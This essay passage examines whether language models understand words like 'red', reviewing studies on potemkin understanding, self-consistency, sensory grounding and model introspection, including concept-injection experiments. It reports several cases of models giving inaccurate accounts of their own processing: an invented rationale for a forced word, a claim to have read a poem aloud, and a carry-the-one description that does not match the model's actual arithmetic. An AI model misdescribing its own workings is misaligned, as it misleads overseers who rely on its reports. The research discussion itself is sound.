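| | Is "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" the right definition? | Is this 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands haikus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who makes the usual mistake | No | No | Yes |
| A model with an unusual misunderstanding | Yes | No | Yes |

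In this example, the definition alone is a keystone for people, because everyone who accepts the right definition also classifies the poems correctly. The model accepts the right definition too, but it misclassifies both poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the facades known as Potemkin villages.

1. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, and the keystone questions catch all of them.
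2. So a person who answers those questions correctly understands the concept.
3. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does.
4. So a model can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

The argument depends on its claim about people. Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds two correctly up to 1000 and then starts adding four, has a misunderstanding that no test on smaller numbers would catch. Mancoridis and colleagues can reply that real pupils don't do this. That is surely true of addition, but researchers would need to check whether it holds for other concepts.

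Even a person's correct definition of a perceptual word isn't a keystone, because it doesn't guarantee that they can apply the word. Someone born blind can correctly define "red" as the colour of blood and ripe tomatoes but be unable to tell which scarf is red. A keystone for ordinary sighted use of "red" would have to include some coloured samples.

### How often correct definitions came with mistakes

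The seven models gave 224 definitions of concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Mancoridis and colleagues judged about 211 of them correct, then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure rate in the paper | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
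| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing something so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

Models made the fewest mistakes when recognising examples, although the first two columns seem to show that they were worst at it. A model that guessed on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task, from 0.275 to 0.55, to make guessing score 1.

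Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model answers each question either correctly or by guessing. If it guesses on a share *g* of the questions and half its guesses are wrong, its error rate is *g*/2, and doubling this gives *g*. A score of 0.55 would then mean that it guessed on 55 per cent of the questions. But *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling seems to inflate the numbers and makes the tables more confusing. The complaint is fair, since the paper puts the doubled rate beside two undoubled rates.

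Some of the mistakes are very unlike a person's. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about its answer, it seemed to recognise the mistake. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake would normally have chosen a word that rhymed.

Other tasks were hard enough that someone might understand the concept and still fail. In game theory, a model might have to write a table of nine outcomes, without using any number twice, so that an exact number of the outcomes were Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task that required producing an example. Each model had only one attempt per concept, so an arithmetic mistake could count as a failure to use the concept.

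The questions about psychological biases had less certain answers. Models had to judge whether Reddit users showed biases such as "naive cynicism", which means assuming that others are more selfish than they are. The researchers took the majority view of three psychologists as correct. Someone who could define naive cynicism might still reasonably disagree with that majority about a particular post.

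Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes the models made, and gave examples to support this, but they didn't measure how a group of people performed on these tasks. We therefore know how often the models' use conflicted with their definitions, but not how much more often this happens with models than with people.

The researchers also made the keystone harder by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. However, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time on each question would pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

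### Whether models accept their own examples

A wrong answer can come from consistently misunderstanding a concept, such as believing that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables, or from applying the concept inconsistently. To tell which was happening, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples that did or didn't fit a concept, such as a slant rhyme, whose sounds are similar but not identical. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether its example fitted the concept. The LessWrong post praises this test, which needs no expert to decide the right answer.

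The researchers doubled these rates too. Halving them gives the share of cases in which a model disagreed with itself.

| Model | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 | 30.5% |
| o1-mini | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent with itself but got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, so some of its failures may have been more like a person's consistent misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same idea, which fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1.

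Another of their tests gave quite different results. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people were related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then graded that answer as wrong.

Across the nine models in this test, the grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which disagreed most with their own examples, had two of the three lowest rates. The rate for o3-mini, which rarely disagreed with its own examples, was 33 per cent. A model that judges rhymes consistently can evidently still grade arguments inconsistently, so neither test measures a model's coherence in general.

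All these models now have successors, so the rates are mainly evidence about systems from 2024 and early 2025. A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), tested whether models would reject definitions of software terms that had been altered to make them wrong. Sixty-nine of the altered definitions were accepted by every model.

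Reasoning didn't always help models reject faulty definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. One definition described a backup component that takes over when a failure occurs, without saying that the failure must be in the main component. In some other cases, a model mentioned the fault in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 described an apple as mostly white and then called it red.

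These results make a correct definition weaker evidence of understanding. If a model can recite a term's definition but doesn't flag a version that is missing an essential part, it may be relying on familiar wording. But an engineer reading quickly might also fill in the missing words without noticing, so the comparison with people matters here too.

### Knowing that a word involves the senses

A model might also know that a word is related to the senses but not mention this when people would. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity.

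They used another language model to sort the answers into four groups: sensations and movements, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. For each noun, they calculated the share of answers in each group and correlated these shares with those from an earlier study of people. The correlations hardly changed when a human coder instead sorted the answers from three of the models.

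Models mentioned sensations and movements about as often as people did, but for different words. Suppose people give sensory answers half the time for "art" and never for "theory", while a model does the reverse. Both mention the senses equally often overall, but the correlation between their rates for the two words is −1. For sensations and movements, the highest correlation between any model and people was 0.35. Averaged over all four groups of answers, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest correlation, 0.375, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.26. Models also gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions less.

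Chlapanis and colleagues then asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to colour, sound or morality. On this task, the models' answers were much closer to people's.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Expected correlation between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.375 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.36 | 0.91 |
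| Rating 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 in the main text, 0.78 in the appendix |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the ratings, and whether it still fell short of people depends on which of the two human figures is right. On the sensory scales alone, it scored 0.84 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89. These scores differ clearly from the earlier results of Xu and colleagues, who found that models' ratings matched people's much less closely for sensory features than for emotional ones. Some leading models still rated movement poorly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was only 0.12.

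Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover this information when a question names the sense or emotion, but don't use it as people do when listing properties freely. They found some support for this by separating the internal states of two small Gemma models into many features, some of which tracked people's sensory ratings better than the models' own ratings did. When they strengthened one sensory feature, the share of answers about sensations and movements rose by 5.3 percentage points. However, some of the features also responded to unrelated words, so they weren't purely sensory.

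The gap between 0.36 and 0.91 makes the models look less human than they are. The higher figure compares one large group of people with another, and averaging over a group removes most individual differences. If answers from two single people correlate at *ρ*, the standard formula for the correlation between two groups of *n* people is

*r* = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In the study with 236 words, about 30 people answered for each word. With *n* = 30 and *r* = 0.909, the formula gives *ρ* ≈ 0.25. One person's answers would then correlate with the group's at about √(0.25 × 0.909), or 0.48, which is much closer to the best model's 0.36. The comparison still somewhat favors the model, because the researchers averaged its answers over ten runs, and averaging would make a person's answers more reliable too. Models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so random variation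 can't explain the whole difference.

Models also differed from people on concrete words, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, while two groups of people would correlate at over 0.9. Concrete words name things that people can perceive, so this result is probably more relevant to "red" and "bitter" than the results for "justice".

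Still, a low score on these lists isn't a conflict between a model's explanations and its use. Someone may say she relates "coffee" strongly to smell, then list "morning", "caffeine", "work" and "expensive" when asked what comes to mind. She hasn't contradicted herself, and she can tell whether the coffee smells burnt.

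## Where a model's self-explanations come from

When Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30 per cent as its rule for calling an apple red, it may have been repeating the kind of rule people give when asked for one. A model that has already named some colours can also look back at its answers and state a rule that fits them, as anyone reading the conversation could. A third possibility is that the internal process that led the model to answer "red" may also have shaped its explanation. Only this third case would be introspection, which means reporting on one's own states by some better means than an outsider's guess.

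An explanation can draw on several of these sources at once, and its wording rarely shows which ones. Experimenters have found ways to check for each.

| Possible source | What an experimenter can do | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanations in the training text | Find out by other means how the model did the task | The model describes how people do it, although it did something else |
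| The model's own earlier output | Show the same output to someone else | The other reader explains it equally well |
| The model's internal states | Change a state before the model has written anything that reveals it | The explanation changes to match |

### Carrying the one

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions calculation as something models can fail to describe accurately.

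Schools teach addition by carrying the one, so the model had plenty of text to learn that explanation from. It also learned to get sums right, and nothing obvious in its training required the explanation to match the method. A similar gap between skill and explanation may explain why a vision-language model's stated threshold has so little to do with its answers about red, though nobody seems to have traced the circuits behind those answers.

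A false detail sometimes reveals that an explanation is borrowed. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, and revising. It also claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do.

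Comșa and Shanahan consider a more charitable reading of the rest of Gemini's account. "Thinking about" elephants might correspond to activity in the parts of the model that represent elephants, and the rhyme in the first two lines did influence the later ones. They still think Gemini was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work, because nothing suggests that the process it described caused the description. Without the claim about reading aloud, the account would have been harder for a reader to fault but no better founded.

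### Guessing from its own words

In their other case, Comșa and Shanahan asked about a chatbot's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. People have no such setting, so they don't describe one from experience. If the model gives a word the probability *p*, a temperature of *T* replaces *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the next word must be "red" or "scarlet", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "red" to about 0.94, and a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to about 0.72.

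Gemini 1.0 Pro doesn't receive its sampling temperature as input. When Comșa and Shanahan asked it to estimate the temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and judge the temperature from that. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Both answers were correct, but the model sometimes answered incorrectly, and they didn't measure how often.

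They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature helped cause the report, by affecting the style of the sentence from which the model judged the temperature. But anyone who read about the quivering scents could have made the same guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe a stricter proposal, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same computation or less. Gemini's guess doesn't seem to meet that standard.

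Inference of this kind can still produce faithful explanations. A model may describe its rule more accurately if asked after it has named the colours of 20 scarves than if asked before, because it can reread its answers. It would have learned how it uses "red" from those answers, as a careful customer might.

### Asking a model about its own grammar

To test whether a model has any better access to itself than that, researchers need something about the model that they can both measure directly and ask it about. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used grammar. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right, and researchers can ask a model the same question. With an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, they can also measure the probability the model assigns to the sentence.

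They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The scarves are red" and "The scarves is red". If *S*₁ is the first sentence and *S*₂ the second, the direct measure of the model's preference is

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂).

A positive number means that the model finds the first sentence more probable. The researchers also put questions to the model, such as which of the two is the better English sentence, and had it answer "1" or "2". For questions that offered a choice, they compared the probabilities of the two answers, then swapped the order of the sentences and took the average:

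ΔMeta = ½ [(log *P*("1") − log *P*("2")) in the original order + (log *P*("2") − log *P*("1")) in the swapped order].

The swap cancels any general tendency to answer "1". If a model can access the knowledge it uses to produce sentences, the two measures should agree.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 pairs and eight versions of the question. The models did well by both measures. Small models did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when they asked questions. Yet the two measures agreed little more than chance would predict. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where

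κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the model's probabilities and its answers to the question each picked the right sentence in 90 of 100 pairs, they would agree on about 82 pairs even if their mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agree on 86 or 87 pairs, and that the answers are also wrong on only about three of the ten pairs that the probabilities get wrong.

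Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection, because a model might still have weak access to its own probabilities that other models lack. So Song and colleagues checked whether each model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted other models' probabilities, including those of near-identical models. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For this comparison, they kept only the 294 pairs on which the models and methods disagreed most.

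The researchers found that models had no advantage in predicting their own probabilities. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers predicted a near-identical model's probabilities about as well. After accounting for how similar each pair of models was, the researchers found that models predicted themselves slightly worse than similarity alone would suggest. A second experiment, in which models chose between two ways to continue a text, gave the same result with Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

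Any advantage over a near-identical model would be hard to see because the two models' probabilities are so similar. But models had no special advantage over less similar relatives either, so this similarity can't explain the whole result. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. They conclude that a model's answers about grammar reflect real knowledge of English, but that this knowledge differs from what the model uses to produce sentences.

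The study doesn't show that the same is true of "red". A similar experiment could test this by measuring how likely a vision-language model is to call each of a set of drawings red, then checking whether its own stated threshold predicts those likelihoods better than a near-identical model's threshold does. If it didn't, the threshold would be no more informative about that model than about the other model.

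### Learning to predict oneself

Felix Binder and colleagues had reported the opposite result in *Looking Inward* (2024). According to Song and colleagues, Binder's team fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the answer's second character. If a model would call a teal scarf "blue", the correct prediction is "l". A model predicted its own answers better than a different model did after training on the same facts about it. Binder's team concluded that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning information about that behaviour that others lack.

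Song and colleagues object that the other models may have done worse because they differed in many ways from the model they were predicting. Comșa and Shanahan add that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. Even if the effect is real, the model may just work out its answer internally and read off the second character of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, but a model could predict that it will say "blue" without knowing anything about why.

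Two other studies that Lindsey summarises are more relevant to the rules models state. Rudolf Laine and colleagues described situations in which either of two rules would apply equally well, and asked models which one they would use. The models did only slightly better than chance. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options by giving randomly chosen weights to their features. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of its choices, and further training made its reports more accurate.

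Singh and colleagues note that GPT-4o might have been reporting something it had stored about itself, without observing its own decisions. Such stored knowledge would be enough for stating a rule. A person can know that she calls apples red when they are at least half red without observing each decision. An experimenter could train a vision-language model to call drawings red when they are at least 35 per cent red, then ask for its threshold. If it answered 35 per cent, this would show that models can learn to state their own rules for "red", and the failures in the threshold study might reflect a lack of suitable training.

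### Putting a concept into a model

The experiments so far compare a model's self-reports with its behavior. Lindsey, of Anthropic, instead changed the model's internal state and checked whether its self-reports changed too. He first published the work in October 2025.

To obtain a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, when someone asked it to talk about bread. He then subtracted the average of its activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread. During a later conversation he added a multiple of it to the model's activations *h* at one layer:

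*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first might have written "bread" because of the injection, then inferred from its own text that something was odd. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

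Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just have an urge to say a word such as "bread". He admits that he has only indirect evidence for this last condition. Models often failed his tests. With "ocean" injected, one model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

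One of Lindsey's examples involves a perceptual word. He made a pattern from text typed in capital letters and injected it into Opus 4.1, which reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. The experiment involved no sound, and the model presumably connected capitals with loudness because people type in capitals to shout. So the injected pattern may have caused the report, while the word "loud" came from what people write.

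Another experiment shows that a model can consult an internal state and then make up a reason for its answer. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer didn't have this effect, so the model must have been using some trace of its earlier state. From that trace it could learn at most that it had been about to say "bread", and its explanation of why had no such basis.

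### Whether the model can tell what was injected

Noticing an injection and recognising its content may be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, recounts an argument that noticing is the better test. The pattern for "bread" can obviously make a model say "bread", but it has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see how it could make a model claim that one had occurred.

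In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen reported the injection 54 per cent of the time and Llama 32 per cent, with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. About 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent.

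When the models guessed wrong, both gave common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model that dimly recognised the concept should make wrong guesses that are close to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Correct guesses tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it noticed injections about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. The correct names come from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the word.

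In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer evidence that models have access to the content of an injected concept. They stopped the injection early and found that the model retained information that distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave a lasting trace and make the concept's word more likely without the model recognising the concept. That seems right, but it makes recognition very hard to demonstrate, since any evidence of recognition is also evidence that the word has become more likely.

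Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect even the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything unusual. Singh's team added trials without an injection, in which they instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. They still couldn't reliably tell injections from prompt manipulation when the researchers offered "manipulated by the prompt" as a separate answer.

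They also argue that detecting injections wouldn't be enough to show that a model introspects. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a limit, and it would often be right without representing anything about itself. They conclude only that these experiments haven't shown that models introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

Only Anthropic can inject patterns into Claude Opus 4.1, so none of these replies tested it, and it may have abilities that the open models lack. But explaining why an apple counts as red requires more than detecting that something is unusual. The model would have to know which features of the drawing led it to say "red", and nobody has shown that a model can find this out by introspection.

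### "Loop", "shimmer" and "pulse"

Models also use perceptual words for their own processing. Zachary Dadfar, an independent researcher, argues in *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) that some of these words track what happens inside the model. He told models to make 1,000 numbered observations of how they processed the question "what are you?" and to invent words for what they found. Llama 3.1 70B's words included "loop", "pulse" and "shimmer".

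For each run, Dadfar counted words from several families. The "shimmer" family includes "flicker" and "glimmer", and the "pulse" family includes "rhythm" and "throb". He compared the counts with measures of the model's activation size at each token.

| Word family | What Dadfar compared it with | Correlation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | How closely the size at one token follows the size at the token before | 0.44 | 50 |
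| surge | The largest size in the run | 0.44 | 50 |
| pulse | The strength of slow rhythms in the size | 0.29 | 50 |
| shimmer | How much the size varies over the run | 0.33 | 70, with steering |

Dadfar calls his result for "pulse" preliminary. It falls just short of statistical significance when he corrects the measure of rhythm for the length of the run, and it disappears when he compares only the order of the runs.

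The model only used "shimmer" often enough to study when he steered it by adding a pattern to its activations, much as Lindsey did. He made the pattern by comparing the model's activations for "glint" when it described itself with those for "glint" when it described a lake. The change in the number of "shimmer" words between ordinary and steered runs correlated at 0.36 with the change in how much the activations varied.

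The length of the runs might explain this. They ranged from about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens, and Dadfar used raw counts, so a run that was ten times as long had ten times as many chances to include "shimmer". If longer runs also have more variable activations, the two will rise together even if the word tracks nothing. The standard correction for a third quantity *z* is

*r*ₓᵧ·𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

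If the change in "shimmer" words and the change in variability each correlate with the change in length at 0.6, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them, and the corrected figure would be zero. Dadfar doesn't report how strongly either correlates with length, so we can't tell how much of the result would remain after correcting for it.

Dadfar leaves out the correction on purpose. In his view, length is a result of introspection, because a model that examines itself more deeply writes more and uses more of these words. But a model can also write more because it gets stuck repeating itself, which is why he excluded nine steered runs from another analysis.

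Dadfar has a better argument about "loop". He had the model write about roller coasters, knitting and other things with loops. These texts were long and full of the word, but its correlation with the activations was only 0.05, which counts against a simple effect of length. But he had only 25 such texts, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.44. An essay on roller coasters will also contain "loop" often, whether or not its prose is repetitive. In the runs where the model wrote about itself, "loop" had a barely higher correlation with the activations than "pull", Dadfar's name for each numbered observation, which correlated at 0.40. The number of times a model writes "pull" depends partly on how many observations it writes.

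The model might also have called its processing a loop based on the repetition in its own text. Repetitive text would probably make its activations more similar from one token to the next, so the word "loop" would correlate with that similarity even without introspection. Dadfar suggests checking whether "loop" appears in the stretches of a run where the activations repeat. To distinguish introspection from inference from the text, he would also need to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

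### Whether anything shimmers

Even if "shimmer" does track how much a model's activations vary, the word might not be about the activations. In ordinary descriptions of waves and electricity, "surge" correlated with the largest activations at 0.60, more strongly than when the model described itself, but the word was still about waves and electricity.

If a model did use "shimmer" to report on its activations, the report could be accurate even if the model experienced nothing. People say light shimmers when its brightness flickers, and an engineer could use the word for an unsteady voltage because it varies in a similar way. Researchers can check an activation pattern, unlike the sensation in Wittgenstein's diary, but checking it doesn't tell them whether it feels like anything to the model.

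The words models choose for themselves also depend heavily on the prompt. Dadfar asked three leading chatbots to end each run with one word for what they had found. With a neutral prompt, all 34 runs ended with words such as "wondering" and "presence". When the prompt said that the model was "just processing", 91 per cent of the final words were mechanical, most often "process". People are suggestible too, but a report that one sentence can reverse is poor evidence of whether the system has experiences or what they are like.

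Models even report experiences they almost certainly don't have. When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether it detected a feeling of having hands, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time at one setting.

A model's denial that it experiences anything is no better evidence than a claim that it does. Lindsey found that some Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to refuse less did better. A model may have learned to say it has no inner life, just as another may have learned "shimmer" from people who write about their inner lives.

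Lindsey leaves open whether models have experiences, as do Comșa and Shanahan. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the answer depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true. On the higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when the system has a suitable thought about being in that state. If this is right, introspective access might be enough for experience, and evidence that a model represents its own states would matter a great deal. Singh and colleagues think the experiments haven't yet provided that evidence. On other theories, such as those that tie experience to a living body, even a perfectly accurate report of "shimmer" wouldn't help settle whether the model has experiences.

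## Whether a wrong explanation shows a lack of understanding

A model that explains "red" by repeating what people say about the word can easily be wrong about its own use of the word. Whether that counts against its understanding depends mainly on the first premise of the argument from conflict, which is that a speaker who understands a word gives self-explanations that agree with their use of it, unless something such as a slip interferes. But people's self-explanations often disagree with their use of words they plainly understand, and a slip is seldom the reason.

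### Skills that people can't put into words

English speakers say "a big red scarf" and find "a red big scarf" odd. Few could state the rule that size comes before colour, yet nobody doubts that they understand "big" and "red". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) quotes the psychologist George Mandler, who listed "deep syntactic structures" among the things that people cannot consciously experience.

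In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle considers a boy learning chess. Ryle argues that the boy knows how to play if he makes only permitted moves and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one, even if he can't state the rules. Being able to recite the rules isn't enough if he doesn't make the right moves.

Ryle also argues that intelligent action can't always depend on thinking of a rule first.

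1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly, for instance by choosing a rule that doesn't fit the case.
3. So considering the rule intelligently would require first considering another rule, and so on without end.
4. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

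If Ryle is right, someone who calls a scarf red needn't have consulted any rule, including one that she states afterwards.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2001 that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". They hold that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way is a way to ride it. But they allow that a person may know this only in a practical manner, without being able to put it into words, so their view doesn't support the premise either.

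### The stockings on the right

Unlike the chess player, who has no explanation to give, the people Nisbett and Wilson studied gave explanations that were probably false. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

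In another study, eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, learning a relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide" in the detergent test) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as reasons for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

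About a third accepted that the pairs had influenced them when the researchers asked directly. To see whether these students really knew, Nisbett and Wilson calculated

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / students whom the pair influenced.

The researchers used subtraction to estimate how many answers the word pair had prompted. Suppose 20 of 100 students who had learned the pair said "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who hadn't. The pair then accounts for about 10 answers. If 15 students credit the pair for their answer, the ratio of students who credit it to answers it accounts for is 150 per cent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so the students seem to have been guessing.

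Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. In one study that strongly supports this, students read a scene from a novel and judged how much a particular passage had added to its emotional impact. Other students, who read the scene without the passage, predicted how much it would have added. The two groups gave almost the same answers, and both were wrong, since the passage had made no detectable difference.

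The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in these studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. A student whose mother used Tide may have been right that this mattered more than "ocean-moon".

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is about the process. A shopper might know how she decided without knowing that the stockings' position influenced her. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the argument from conflict, which works only if the reasons people give correctly identify what led them to their answers.

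People are probably even worse at explaining how they perceive things. Nisbett and Wilson say it would be absurd to ask someone how much she relied on converging lines to judge depth. Similarly, a white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp because the visual system adjusts for the light, but the person looking at it can't say how. We should therefore expect speakers' accounts of how they apply perceptual words to be among their least accurate.

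### Zips, elms and arthritis

People also overestimate how well they can explain things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated themselves on a seven-point scale, wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, and then gave themselves lower ratings. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

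People can use a zip without being able to explain how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does, and notes that English uses "How does this work?" for both. "Do you understand 'red'?" is ambiguous in a similar way. People who ask this usually want to know whether someone can use the word, but a philosopher may want to know whether they know what their use of it depends on.

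People overrate their knowledge of word meanings too. *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* reports experiments in which children and adults underestimated how much they relied on outside sources to determine exactly what a word refers to. The effect was stronger in young children.

Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that such reliance is normal. He said that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech, but that his words "elm" and "beech" still referred to different trees because other people could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

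Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a speaker whose explanation of a word is wrong. A man knows a good deal about arthritis, including that he has it in his wrists and that older people often get it. Then he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong. Burge argues that the man had false beliefs about arthritis all along, rather than true beliefs about some other ailment he called "arthritis". Both the man and the doctor understand the correction this way.

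Burge also discusses people who apply a colour word slightly too widely. They explain "red" by mentioning blood and fire engines, as anyone would, but also call some things red whose colour is just outside the word's range. A second look doesn't change their minds, but they accept correction when other speakers all disagree with them. Burge would say that they were using the ordinary word "red" but getting some shades wrong.

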